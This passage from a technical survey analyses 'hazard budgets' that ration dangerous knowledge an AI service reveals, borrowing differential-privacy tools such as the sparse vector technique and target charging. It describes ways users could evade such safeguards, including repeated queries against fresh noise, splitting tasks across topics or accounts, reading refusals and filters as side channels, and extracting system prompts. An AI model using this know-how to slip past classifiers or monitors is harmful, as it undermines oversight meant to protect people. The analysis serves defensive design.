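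Some evidence also suggests that simple addition can overstate the total. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs in which AI agents exchanged messages and counted when each protected value was first disclosed. Of 311 first disclosures, 188 happened between steps 1 and 3, and the paper reports no sustained accumulation after that. Even so, 69 happened between steps 10 and 20, a higher rate per step than between steps 5 and 10.

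### What honest users lose

A limit on leakage also limits how much an honest user can learn. Glukhov and colleagues measure an answer's usefulness by how much it tells the user about the user's own question, and prove that for any safeguard that meets the condition on single answers

usefulness ≤ ε + (H + P), at its smallest over all forbidden questions and starting beliefs.

H is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the forbidden answer were known. P is what the service's answer reveals about permitted conclusions to the forbidden question.

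For someone asking about bread, H is large because knowing how to make a weapon reveals nothing about yeast. The bound therefore has no practical effect. But H is close to zero for a vaccine researcher who needs the same fact an attacker needs, so the researcher can learn little more than ε unless the answer also supports some permitted conclusion.

With one small ε for everyone, the researcher never gets a useful answer. A service that allows a larger leak on a few flagged answers can help the researcher a few times, which is a reason to have a budget. A service with a very strict limit on unflagged answers would have to flag every question that overlaps with a forbidden one, including many that honest users ask.

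### The bound for selective charging

Glukhov and colleagues do not consider charging for some answers and not others, but their proof makes it easy to work out a bound. The induction behind the theorem allows a separate limit for each answer and adds the limits up. Let F be the most that any flagged answer can leak and U the most that any unflagged answer can leak. Suppose the service gives at most c flagged answers and n unflagged ones. In the additive case, where D is zero,

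total leakage ≤ cF + nU.

In the sparse vector technique, the term for the free results does not grow with n, because a single shift of the threshold covers all of them. No such shift is available for full answers, so the term for free answers grows with each one.

With a limit of 1 nat and 100,000 free answers, each free answer could leak at most 0.00001 nats, even if flagged answers leaked nothing. If flagged answers used half the limit, that would fall to 0.000005 nats.

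Suppose free answers about a question with four candidates are nearly always uninformative but occasionally reveal the whole answer. A limit of 0.00001 nats would allow such a complete leak at most once in about 139,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 416,000 sample answers with no complete leak. That result would apply only to queries like those in the sample, while U has to cover the worst query an attacker could find.

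Whether 1 nat is a sensible total depends on the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* gives a formula for the best chance of guessing a secret after a given amount of leakage. With a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code is at most 34%. By the same formula, a budget of 1 nat allows about a 10% chance of guessing the code, but about a 91% chance of guessing the answer to a question with four plausible answers. A single limit in nats would therefore protect forbidden questions very unevenly, because they differ in how many plausible answers they have.

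The flagged term is also restrictive. If half of the 1-nat limit is split across c = 10 flagged answers, F is 0.05 nats per answer. An answer that settles a choice between four equally likely options leaks 1.39 nats, so one such answer would exceed the whole limit. A service that wants flagged answers to be useful needs a much larger total, and it has to argue that the dangerous project requires more information than that total. That argument is plausible for a long project with many unknown steps, but hard to make when only one fact is missing.

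### What could certify a free answer

A classifier's score measures how dangerous an answer looks, so it cannot establish U. It would help to prove that the answer would have been nearly the same without the hazardous knowledge.

One way to preserve the guarantee is to build uncharged answers only from material already charged to the user's budget. Glukhov and colleagues prove that reworking earlier answers adds no leakage, and the same property lets Hardt and Rothblum release numbers from their hypothesis without a charge. A service could therefore summarise, translate or correct its earlier answers, but it could not answer a new question.

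Another approach is to compare the model with a reference that lacks the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* does this for private documents. Its reference is built from the replies of a cloud model that never sees the document, and any departure from that reference counts against the budget. An answer that follows the reference exactly uses none of the budget, however long it is. The guarantee holds whatever the cloud model replies. Budgets add across answers, so n answers with a budget of β each can leak up to nβ about the same document. For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent reference would be a fallback model trained without the dangerous material.

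Research on copyright makes similar comparisons. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) requires a model's outputs to stay close to those of a model that had no access to a given work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) compares what a user produces to what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the protected works. The term "clean room" comes from an engineering practice in which a team builds a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original.

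The form of these guarantees is promising, but they protect expression, which is what copyright covers. The 2023 paper explicitly allows a model to use the ideas and information in a protected work, and those are what a hazard budget is supposed to ration. A protected book is also easy to identify and leave out of training, whereas a hazardous fact may appear in thousands of documents or follow from several harmless ones, so a model trained without the obvious sources might still produce it.

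### Target charging

One extension of the sparse vector technique appears to fit the problem because it publishes full results and charges for only some of them. The extension, from *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations* (Cohen and Lyu, 2023), lets an analyst run any sequence of private computations on a database, such as computing an average, finding cluster centres or training a model. (This is Xin Lyu, not the Lyu of the 2016 paper.) Each computation comes with a target, which is a set of possible outcomes. The data holder publishes every result, adds one to a counter when a result falls in its target, and stops after τ hits. A result that misses its target adds essentially nothing to the privacy loss.

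The condition is that each computation must already be ε-differentially private by itself. Their definition of a target shows why. Take two neighbouring datasets. The output of the computation has to split into two parts:

1. With probability p, the result comes from a distribution that is the same for both datasets.
2. Otherwise, it comes from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The versions for the two datasets may differ by at most a factor of e^ε in any probability, and each must fall in the target with probability at least q.

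The result reveals nothing about which dataset is real in the first case, and a little in the second. In the second case, the counter records a hit with probability at least q, so there are on average at most 1/q such computations per hit. The total privacy loss is therefore about τε/q, except with a small probability that shrinks exponentially as τ grows.

Cohen and Lyu also show that good targets are easy to find. The analyst can name any one outcome as the expected one and make everything else the target. Then q is at least 1/(e^ε + 1), which is close to a half when ε is small, so each hit counts as about two computations. That number rises quickly as the computations become less private, from about 2.1 at ε = 0.1 to about 149 at ε = 5.

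A language model's answer does not meet the theorem's condition that each loss be small and known. If a model knows a hazardous fact and states it, a model that lacks the fact may have almost no chance of producing the same text, so no small ε bounds the difference. Charging for flagged answers does not fix this, because the theorem turns many small, known losses into a smaller total but cannot make an unlimited loss finite.

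In a hazard budget, q would be the probability that the classifier flags an answer in which the hazardous knowledge made a difference. Ten flags would correspond to about 11 such answers if the classifier flagged 90% of them, but about 1,000 if it flagged 1%. The definition also requires q to hold for every computation, so q must be the detection rate on the queries that the classifier handles worst. An attacker who splits up a task is looking for those queries, and the detection rate on them may be close to zero.

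Target charging also saves least when the cutoff is small, and a hazard budget would normally have a cutoff as small as possible. Cohen and Lyu need the number of hits to be fairly large, on the order of ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a one-in-a-million failure probability, this is about 14. With fewer hits, the data holder effectively still has to budget for that many.

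### Pricing a flagged answer

Instead of taking one unit per flag, a service could charge each flagged answer by its leakage, and Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), relate leakage to the number of queries an attacker needs. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden target through the model's replies. If each reply leaks I bits about a target with K equally likely values, and the attacker accepts an error rate of η, the number of queries N must satisfy

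N ≥ ((1 − η) · log₂K − 1) / I.

For a secret with a million possible values and an error rate of 10%, the numerator is about 17 bits. If no flagged answer leaks more than 2 bits, the attacker needs at least nine of them, so a cutoff of eight would keep the error rate above 10%. This assumes that the answers are independent once the secret is fixed and that unflagged answers leak nothing.

The paper's headline formula, log₂(1/η)/I, is simpler, but it cannot be a general minimum. If the target is a yes-or-no fact and the model states it, one reply of 1 bit is enough for zero error, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven replies for an error rate of 1%. The version with K follows from a standard inequality and does not have this problem.

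The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, getting past a model's safety training, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the measured leakage. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when the service showed only its answers, about a hundred when it also showed the probabilities of individual words, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning. The amount deducted from the hazard budget for an answer should therefore depend on everything the service displays with it. However, in the attacks on safety training, the leakage measured was only information about whether the attack would succeed, so not all of the measured leakage was hazardous knowledge.

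A more basic problem is that the estimates can be too low. Kaneko and Baldwin take the highest of three lower bounds on leakage, which is still a lower bound, so a service that charged by it could undercharge by any amount. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a detector that watches AI agents for slow leaks of passwords and other credentials. The detector keeps a cumulative leakage score and warns, edits or blocks as the score approaches a budget. The paper says this learned signal can catch leaks too gradual for checks on single turns, but does not claim that it enforces a hard limit. It says a hard limit would require either an estimate that errs on the high side or a separately verified way of controlling where information flows.

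The present methods can rank flagged answers by how much each should be charged against the hazard budget, which improves on charging one unit for each, but they cannot supply the F in the selective-charging bound.

### One budget or one for each topic

A single budget can block people who work across fields. A security consultant who has used all ten flagged answers on computer intrusion would be refused a first question about a toxin. Separate budgets for each topic would avoid this, and a refinement of the sparse vector technique works similarly.

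Kaplan and colleagues observed that the standard technique counts every "above" against everyone's privacy budget, including people whose records did not contribute to it. Their algorithm gives each record its own counter. After an "above", it raises the counters of only the records that contributed to that query, and a record that contributed partially has its counter raised by a fraction. When a record's counter reaches a limit k, the algorithm deletes the record from the database and goes on answering. The privacy loss then depends on the largest number of "above" results to which any one record contributed. If there are 1,000 such results but no record contributed to more than three, the loss depends on the three. Cohen and Lyu later used their own technique to simplify the method, reduce its error, and allow the noisy count to be published with each "above" without additional privacy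 loss.

In a hazard budget, topics could take the place of records. With 20 topics and a cutoff of 5 for each, a user could get 100 flagged answers, but no more than 5 on any topic. This is reasonable if the topics are independent, so that help with one brings the user no closer to harm in another, but often they are not. Making a dangerous substance and spreading it might fall under two topics but belong to one plan, and a user with two budgets could get twice as much help with that plan. Differential privacy has a similar limitation, since its guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records an attacker is interested in.

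Keeping a separate budget for each harmful goal, and charging a flagged answer to every goal it serves, would be safer. The fractional charges of Kaplan and colleagues fit this well. An answer that is central to one goal and marginal to another could use a full unit of the first budget and a tenth of a unit of the second. But the classifier would have to judge which goals an answer serves, which is harder than judging whether it looks dangerous.

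### After the cutoff

The hazard scheme keeps answering unflagged queries after the cutoff, because a user who has used up the budget may still want help with harmless tasks such as a spreadsheet. But each later query produces a visible answer or refusal, and nothing limits the number of refusals. In this respect the scheme resembles the variants without a cutoff, which Lyu and colleagues showed to have no finite privacy guarantee.

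The resemblance matters whenever the flags depend on the secret. Suppose the classifier scores draft answers and the secret has two possible values. The classifier flags a certain kind of draft 60% of the time under the first value and 40% under the second. A user with no budget left sends 100 queries that produce this kind of draft. If the first value is true, about 60 get refusals and 40 get answers, a pattern that is (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300, times as likely under the first value as under the second. The pattern of refusals is nearly enough to identify the secret, even though disclosure was supposed to end when the budget ran out. Cohen and Lyu point out that withholding a result also reveals something about the data, and their method counts the decision to withhold as its own private computation.

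Refusals are harmless if the flags do not depend on the secret. A classifier that sees only the prompt and uses a public list of restricted topics would flag the same queries whatever the secret was, so its refusals would reveal nothing about the secret. A classifier trained on hazardous material does not see the model's draft either, but its refusals may still show which details its developers consider dangerous.

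Even if refusals are harmless, unflagged answers keep adding to nU. The service could also limit n and close the account once the limit is reached, which would restore the bound but cut off honest users. Deleting records, as the algorithm of Kaplan and colleagues does, is less drastic. Once a record is deleted, every later output is exactly what it would have been if the record had never been there, so the algorithm can continue indefinitely with no further privacy loss for the person whose record it was. Refusing flagged queries does not achieve this, because the model still has the knowledge and can use it in unflagged answers.

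*Answer-Only Disclosure* comes closer. When its budget runs out, the system continues with the public reference alone instead of refusing, so the private document has no further influence on the answer. A system with a hazard budget could similarly send all of a user's queries, flagged or not, to a fallback model once the budget is gone. The user would still have a working assistant, though perhaps a less capable one. The sum nU would stop growing to the extent that the fallback model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

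## What noise on the threshold would do

The sparse vector technique adds random noise before every comparison, and a hazard budget could do the same. In a database, the noise is necessary because each "above" or "below" answer depends on confidential records. Whether a hazard budget has anything comparable to protect depends mainly on what its classifier reads.

### Flags that give something away

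As with refusals after the cutoff, a flag that depends only on the prompt reveals nothing about the hazardous knowledge in the model's answer, so adding noise would protect nothing. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies a general form of this condition for database systems that refuse any query whose answer would breach privacy. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that someone who has only the past queries and answers must be able to reproduce each decision to answer or refuse. A classifier that reads only the prompt comes close to meeting this condition.

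A classifier that reads the draft answer does not meet the condition. If it flags a draft only when the user's guess about a hazardous fact is right, a single refusal after the cutoff confirms the guess.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed how much can leak through filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. Such a filter blocks a passage only if the training data contains it, so a block confirms that the passage is there. The researchers used this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to work out that its training data probably ended in October 2021. In a simulation with small open models, they put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys into the filter but not into the models, so any leak had to come from the blocking. They recovered about 90% of the keys with some 340,000 queries on average.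 A hazard classifier reacts to subject matter more than to exact strings, so each of its flags would probably reveal less.

Later work found a similar leak without any filter. Fairoze and colleagues describe "suppression", a model's systematic avoidance of a value it has to protect. Across eight commercial models, suppression rose with leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95). More detailed instructions to keep the secret increased the leakage. With Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker's accuracy per digit was 5% under a one-line instruction and 64% under a long policy, where guessing would give 10%. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found the same effect in fiction. Models given stronger instructions to hide a word avoided it so strongly that a second model, asked to pick the story with the secret, did worse than chance, and reversing its choices often gave the right answer.

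Adding noise to the threshold would not reduce this leak, because the leak is in the wording of answers that the classifier lets through. The leak may matter less for hazardous knowledge, though. Fairoze and colleagues note that a general instruction to be discreet names no particular value, so the attacker has nothing to read. Safety training likewise usually forbids subjects rather than single values.

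### Too much noise for one score

So noise is useful only if the classifier reads the answer. With the settings from the earlier hospital example, ε = 1 and c = 10, and the budget split equally, the query noise has scale 40Δ, so the amount of noise needed depends on Δ.

The natural comparison is between the drafts the model would write with and without a hazardous fact. On a hazard score from 0 to 1, the two drafts could differ by nearly 1, so Δ is 1 and the noise scale is 40. With the threshold at 0.5, the service would flag a draft scoring 0.9 about 50.5% of the time and a draft scoring 0.1 about 49.5% of the time. Since it would flag about half of all drafts whatever their score, a user would run out of budget after about 20 queries on any subject.

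The service could reduce the noise by accepting a larger ε. To bring the scale down to 0.05, which would let the classifier tell 0.1 from 0.9 reliably, ε would have to be 800. The guarantee would then allow some result to be e^800 times as likely with the fact as without it, and e^800 is a number with 348 digits. The better budget split that Lyu and colleagues worked out reduces ε to about 450, which is still far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

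The hospital can tolerate noise with a scale of 40 because it counts many people. Expressed as a share of its 10,000 patients, a count also lies between 0 and 1, but one record changes it by at most 0.0001, and the noise has a scale of only 0.004. The score of a single answer has no other records to average over.

A hazard classifier is useful only if its score responds strongly to hazardous content, which means its sensitivity must be high. If the hazardous fact could change the score by at most 0.001, a noise scale of 0.04 would be enough at ε = 1. But the classifier would then give a hazardous draft almost the same score as a harmless one, and the noise would hide the difference.

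No kind of noise can make a flag both strongly private and good at separating hazardous drafts from harmless ones, because such a flag reveals which kind of draft it was applied to. If a flag is ε-differentially private with respect to the hazardous fact, the probability of a flag with the fact is at most e^ε times the probability without it. Suppose a service wants to flag 90% of hazardous drafts and only one in a thousand of their harmless counterparts. The ratio is 900, so ε must be at least ln 900, or about 6.8, for a single flag. Ten independent flags would need a total ε of at least 68.

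Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, prove a similar result for auditors who act on reports from whistleblowers. An organisation that is audited may conclude that someone reported it. Auditors can protect whistleblowers with randomised response, in which chance sometimes overrides the reports in deciding whom to audit. Richter and Kusner require that one report change the probability of any sequence of audits by at most δ. They show that randomised response under this rule can never beat auditing at random by more than δ, however long the audits continue. Their setting has no classifier, but it has the same conflict between responding to one piece of evidence and concealing it.

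Even if a service accepted a nearly random flag, the noise would protect only the flag, because the unflagged answers go out without noise. Debenedetti and colleagues give an example of a guarantee that covered one component but not the whole system. They removed near-duplicates from a set of images and then trained a classifier with differential privacy at a stated ε of 1. Because one image could determine whether many others stayed in the set, the actual privacy loss was at least 7.5.

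Counts do matter if a service pools the histories of different accounts to catch one person using several. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that rejected any query similar to one that any user had already sent. By submitting an image and checking whether it was rejected, they could tell whether another user had sent it, with no mistakes on 2,000 images. With pooled histories, even a classifier that reads prompts would leak other users' questions. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the defence could wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they did not test this.

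The original technique fits that problem fairly well, because the secret is a set of records, the test compares a count with a threshold, and one query changes the count by at most 1. But with noise of scale 40, the threshold would have to be in the hundreds to avoid constant false alarms. The test might detect a large coordinated campaign, but probably not one person who spreads a few dozen requests over ten accounts.

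### Charges caused by noise alone

Noise also uses up the budget by itself, as the false "above" results in the hospital example did. Even for a diagnosis with 300 patients, 200 short of the threshold, the chance of one is

½ · e^(−200/40) ≈ 0.34%.

Even at that low rate, ten such results will turn up in about 3,000 queries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleash the Power of Ellipsis*, call this early halting, because the algorithm stops before it reaches the queries that matter.

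The same arithmetic applies to a hazard score. Leaving aside the privacy guarantee for now, if the service uses noise of scale 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, a harmless query that scores 0.25 falls five scales short, as the diagnosis did, and has the same 0.34% chance of a charge. Someone who sends 10,000 such queries would incur about 34 charges from noise and, with c = 10, lose access to flagged answers less than a third of the way through. For queries that score close to 0, the expected number is only about 0.2 charges in 10,000. The noise therefore mostly affects people whose ordinary work scores in the middle of the range, such as virologists and security engineers, whom the budget was supposed to treat more gently than a flat refusal does. These errors are in addition to any the classifier makes without noise.

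Raising the threshold reduces the number of charges caused by noise, but the threshold needed rises with the number of queries. To expect less than one such charge in 10,000 queries that score 0.25, the service needs a threshold of about 0.68. For a million queries, which a company with many staff on one account might send, it needs about 0.91. A hospital can set its threshold as high as it likes, but the classifier's scores can't exceed 1, and a threshold of 0.91 would miss much of what the classifier is meant to catch.

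### Hiding the boundary from someone probing it

An attacker may learn where a fixed threshold is and keep just below it. Noise might make the threshold harder to find, a benefit that is separate from limiting leakage and applies whether the classifier reads prompts or answers. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, tried something similar with spam filters and intrusion detectors, randomising both how they were trained and how they classified each item. This made them harder to evade, even though the underlying method already involved some randomness.

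Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues accept in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomness can help against attackers who learn by querying a model. But they describe a weakness they call the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a defence holds with probability p on one try and draws fresh noise each time, it holds through N tries with probability only p^N. If the noise is fixed, repeating the same input gives the same result, so the probability stays at p.

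For a hazard budget, the choice between fresh and fixed noise matters most after the cutoff, when the service refuses flagged queries. Suppose noise gives a certain hazardous query a 20% chance of going unflagged. With fresh noise on each try, the chance that the query gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, in five tries and 89% in ten. With fixed noise, it stays at 20% however often the user repeats the query.

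Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect on a defence for image classifiers that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each picture. As the number of tries grew, the version with fresh noise became less reliable than the version with fixed noise. They also tested three defences against a more common attack, which searches for a damaging change to the picture. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to two of them. It weakened the third, which classified 67% of pictures correctly under attack with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. Alternating between two noise patterns was enough to bring it back to 83%, and three patterns closed the gap. These experiments used older image models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to hazard classifiers, but the formula p^N still applies as long as the tries are independent.

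In a database, by contrast, repeating a query can be useful. Liu and colleagues put every query that comes out "below" back in the queue, because testing it again uses no privacy budget and gives one that is truly above the threshold another chance to be flagged. Their repeated tests make the result that draws on the budget more likely, whereas a user of a hazard budget would repeat a query to get the result that uses none of it.

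Fixed noise is therefore the better choice for a hazard budget, but it is hard to fix it in a way that hides much. If the service draws one value for everybody, it has an ordinary secret threshold, and every visible charge or refusal helps to locate it. Similarly, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if a developer reuses a filter that removes near-duplicates from training data, an attacker can learn its settings once and rely on them afterwards. Their attack tolerated an error of about 2% in the threshold, so they rule out a small random shift as a defence. If the service draws a separate value for each account, a person with five accounts gets five draws, and the 67% figure applies again. Noise tied to the wording of the query has a similar weakness, because rewording the query gives a new draw.

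The budget already discourages some probing. Near the threshold about half the queries are flagged, so with c = 10 a user has about 20 tries there before the budget runs out. That protection ends at the cutoff, because refusals don't use up any budget. Limiting the number of refusals would probably do more against persistent users than adding noise.

### Versions with less noise

Two lines of work have made the sparse vector technique more accurate since Lyu and colleagues analysed it. Liu and colleagues use the fact that the analyst sees only "above" or "below", never the noisy answer. Earlier proofs treated the noisy answer as if the analyst saw it too. Without that assumption, the query noise can come from an exponential distribution with the same scale as the Laplace noise it replaces. Exponential noise takes only positive values and has half the variance. The threshold still needs Laplace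 or similar noise, because that noise lets "below" results use none of the privacy budget.

Noise that is always positive pushes every answer upwards, so Liu and colleagues raise the threshold to compensate. Their accuracy bound for a single "above" answer is half of Dwork and Roth's. For a million queries at ε = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the margin of error falls from about 153 to about 76. In their experiments, the whole method improved accuracy measures by 2% to 50%.

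These gains are far too small for a hazard score. Matching the spread of Laplace noise at scale 0.05 would require an ε of about 570, down from 800. Noise would also cause charges somewhat less often. If the service raises the threshold by the average of the noise, a query 200 below the original threshold has a 0.25% chance of a charge, so ten charges take about 4,000 queries instead of 3,000.

*Free Gap Estimates from the Exponential Mechanism, Sparse Vector, Noisy Max* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a discovery that came from software for checking privacy proofs. When a query comes out "above", the algorithm can also release the gap between the noisy answer and the noisy threshold without weakening the privacy guarantee. The gap does not put an upper limit on the hidden threshold, whereas the noisy answer itself, which Roth's lecture notes mistakenly released, does. When the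 proof raises the threshold noise by Δ, it can raise the noise on an "above" query to match, so the gap stays the same. An analyst can use the gaps to improve later estimates of the same counts.

A hazard service would gain little from this, because it already has the exact score and can base its charges on that without any noise. If it showed users the gap, they would learn how far each flagged answer was from the threshold, which would help anyone trying to get under it.

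Ding and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that tests each query up to twice. The first test uses more noise and half the usual budget. If the query passes by a wide margin, the algorithm accepts it and deducts only that half. Otherwise it runs the ordinary test. When most of the large answers are far above the threshold, this can find up to twice as many of them for the same ε. The algorithm can deduct less for a very large count because it is easy to recognise through heavy noise. Varying the deduction with the margin is also an attractive idea for a hazard budget, but the deduction should grow with the margin, because an answer far above a hazard threshold is probably the most dangerous kind.

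## Language models that pay for some tokens and not others

A single hazard score has no other records to average over, so noise that hides a hazardous fact also makes the score useless. Researchers who protect private documents avoid this problem by running many copies of a language model, each with different documents, and having the copies vote on every word. One document can then change only one vote, and the sparse vector technique works on the vote count much as it works on a count of patients. In the resulting systems, only some words of an answer draw on the privacy budget.

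### Voting on the next token

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is about systems that look up documents relevant to a question and put them in the model's prompt. If a hospital did this with its medical records, the answers could reveal a patient's details. Koga and colleagues assume that each document comes from one person and that none were in the model's training data.

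A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In the simpler method, DPVoteRAG, 30 to 50 copies of the model act as voters, and each sees one of the retrieved documents. Every voter proposes the next token, and the system releases the winner of a noisy vote. Each token uses some of the privacy budget, so long answers get cut off. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, an ordinary system replies that it is a novel by F. Scott Fitzgerald. DPVoteRAG runs out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", just before the word "novel".

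Most of that budget went on words that needed no documents. By the third word, every voter has the question and "The Great" in its prompt, and a model that has seen no documents would also continue with "Gatsby". The improved method, DPSparseVoteRAG, takes such words from a model of that kind:

1. Fix the total budget and the budget per paid token, which together set the number of paid tokens, c. With a total ε of 10 and 2 per paid token, c is 5.
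2. Set the threshold at half the number of voters and add threshold noise.
3. Get the next token from a copy of the model that sees no documents.
4. Get a token from every voter, and count the votes for the token from step 3.
5. Add fresh query noise to that count and compare it with the noisy threshold.
6. If the count is higher, output the token from step 3 and charge nothing.
7. Otherwise hold a private vote, output the winner, reduce c by one and draw new threshold noise.
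8. Return to step 3, and stop when the answer is complete or c reaches zero.

Here the system charges the privacy budget only for "below" results, which the privacy proof permits. Half of each charge covers the noisy tests leading up to the token, and half covers the vote. The proof treats each stretch of uncharged tokens and the charged token that ends it as one run of AboveThreshold followed by one private vote, so the charge doesn't depend on the length of the stretch.

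Koga and colleagues tested both methods on 100 questions from each of two standard collections, using Wikipedia in place of a private archive. For OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of correct answers on one collection was as follows, with the best settings for each method:

| Total ε | Paying for every token | Paying only when the vote disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
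| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

Across three models and both collections, DPSparseVoteRAG mostly beat a model without documents once ε reached about 10. The test favoured the method because it included only questions with at least 20 relevant documents. If only one or two documents contain the answer, most voters cannot vote for it, and the method is designed to hide information found in so few documents.

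Selective charging can also make answers worse. With 30 voters and a budget of 1 per charged token, DPSparseVoteRAG got 28% of the questions right at every total from 5 to 40, while charging for every token got 45% at totals of 10 or more. A larger total did not help because the answers were not running out of budget. At this setting the threshold noise has scale 4 and the query noise has scale 8, so a token with no votes passes the test about 10% of the time, and a wrong word from the model without documents goes into the answer. With 50 voters and a budget of 2 per charged token, such a token passes about 0.1% of the time.

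### Film records and class labels

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) uses the sparse vector technique to produce artificial text that resembles a sensitive collection. A model receives a batch of prompts, each containing one sensitive text and a request for something similar. At every step, the system limits the size of the model's next-token scores for each prompt, averages the scores over the batch and draws a token at random from the result. The random draw provides the privacy, and each draw uses some of the budget.

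Another prompt, with no sensitive text, gives public probabilities for the same token. The system measures the distance between the public and private probabilities, adds noise, and compares the result with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is below the threshold, the system draws the token from the public probabilities and uses none of the privacy budget.

This works best for text with a rigid format. One experiment generated film records in JSON, whose brackets and field names are easy to predict. At ε = 1 and the same randomness setting, the system produced about 94 records when every token used the budget, and 74% of them passed a format check. When some tokens could be generated without using the budget, it produced about 893 records, and 93% passed. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens may need to use the budget.

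The better run used a loose threshold of 1.5 on a distance that runs from 0 to 2. At that threshold, the public and private probabilities overlap by only a quarter. A public token could therefore replace a private one even where the sensitive texts made quite different tokens likely. This makes the records less faithful to the originals, which a format check would not detect, but it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

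Before today's chatbots, *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) applied this idea to classifiers, which assign labels such as "spam" to new items. Its algorithm splits a private dataset into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote among them on the label. A wide winning margin means that no single record could have changed the result. The algorithm adds noise to the margin and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the margin passes, the algorithm releases the exact winning label without using any of the privacy budget. Otherwise it gives no label, and it stops after a set number of these failures.

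The accuracy guarantee requires about 40,000 classifiers for 1,000 queries, a cutoff of 10, ε = 1 and a one-in-a-million failure probability. This number grows slowly with the length of the stream, so ten times as many queries would need only about 9% more classifiers.

### When an output can be free

In the two text systems, the tokens that use no privacy budget come from a model that had no access to the private documents. The documents affect only the decision to use that model's token, and the noisy test protects that decision. In Bassily and colleagues' method, the labels that use no budget come from classifiers trained on the private data. These labels can be released without using budget because they would have been the same without any one person's record, which is all that differential privacy requires.

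This is not enough for hazardous knowledge, because agreement among models protects information that only one record contains, and a hazard budget has to ration information however many records contain it. Suppose a service divided its training data among 50 models and deducted nothing from the hazard budget for answers on which they agreed. A dangerous fact that appears in thousands of documents would reach most of the models, so they would agree on it and the service would reveal it without any deduction.

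Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) found a clear case of this difference in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They made 128 overlapping selections from a private collection, with each record in exactly half of them, and adapted a small public model to each selection. The secret was which selection was the real one. Where all 128 models chose the same token, the method added no noise, because the token gave no information about the secret. To test the limits of this protection, they forced models to memorise a marker text. At one budget setting, an attacker could not tell from the output whether the real selection contained the marker, yet the system still produced the marker text at essentially the same rate. They conclude that protection against inference does not protect content, which here means that a memorised recipe for a toxin would also have reached the user.

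A hazard budget therefore needs the stricter condition that the text systems satisfy. Any answer it does not charge for must come from a source that never had the hazardous knowledge.

### Counting only the protected tokens

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops this condition and needs less computation. One model reads the private documents and writes the whole answer. At each token, the method limits the size of the model's scores and adds random noise to them. If the model strongly favours one token, the method adds very little noise and records no privacy loss. Otherwise, it adds more noise and counts the privacy loss towards a running total.

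Wang and colleagues state that tokens without the extra noise have no formal privacy guarantee, although they come from the same model with the same documents in its prompt. The guarantee for the protected tokens treats the choice of tokens and the amount of noise as fixed, but the method sets both using scores that depend on the private documents. These choices can reveal information about the documents, and the running total of privacy loss doesn't include it. Even for the protected tokens, the reported ε is therefore the privacy loss calculated for the noise actually used, rather than a limit that holds for every possible set of documents.

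Wang and colleagues chose this rule because models tend to be confident about generic text. But a model may be just as confident when it copies a name or a diagnosis from a record in its prompt, and the rule would not count those tokens. In attacks designed to extract the documents, the method cut word-for-word copying from the same model by 52% on one set of medical conversations but by only 4% on a collection of company emails.

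The average ε per token also fell by 22% for one model and 34% for another as answers grew from 100 to 256 tokens. The ε per protected token hardly changed, but a smaller share of the tokens was protected. A hazard budget that uses its full model for unflagged queries can mislead its operator in the same way, because more of the budget remains when the classifier misses more hazardous queries.

### How many answers one ε covers

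DPSparseVoteRAG accounts for every token, but its guarantee applies to only one answer. In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in five document systems, Zhang (2026) calculates that a hundred answers at ε = 10 have a combined bound of 1,000, and that even the best general composition rule lowers that by less than 0.0001. Someone with 20 records in the collection has a bound of up to 200 for a single answer. DPSparseVoteRAG uses the relaxed definition of differential privacy, and for a person with only two records, the general conversion raises the allowed probability of failure above 1, which leaves no guarantee.

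Three of the five systems in the survey report such a budget for each answer. A fourth gives every document its own budget and retires the document when that runs out, as Kaplan and colleagues' algorithm does with records. Popular documents are therefore retired quickly. If each document can serve only one query, a document relevant to 1% of queries has an even chance of being retired after about 70 queries, and one relevant to 25% of queries after fewer than three. The fifth system uses its whole budget in advance to create an artificial version of the collection. It can then answer any number of questions from that version without using more budget, provided it never returns to the originals, but later queries cannot draw on anything the artificial version failed to preserve.

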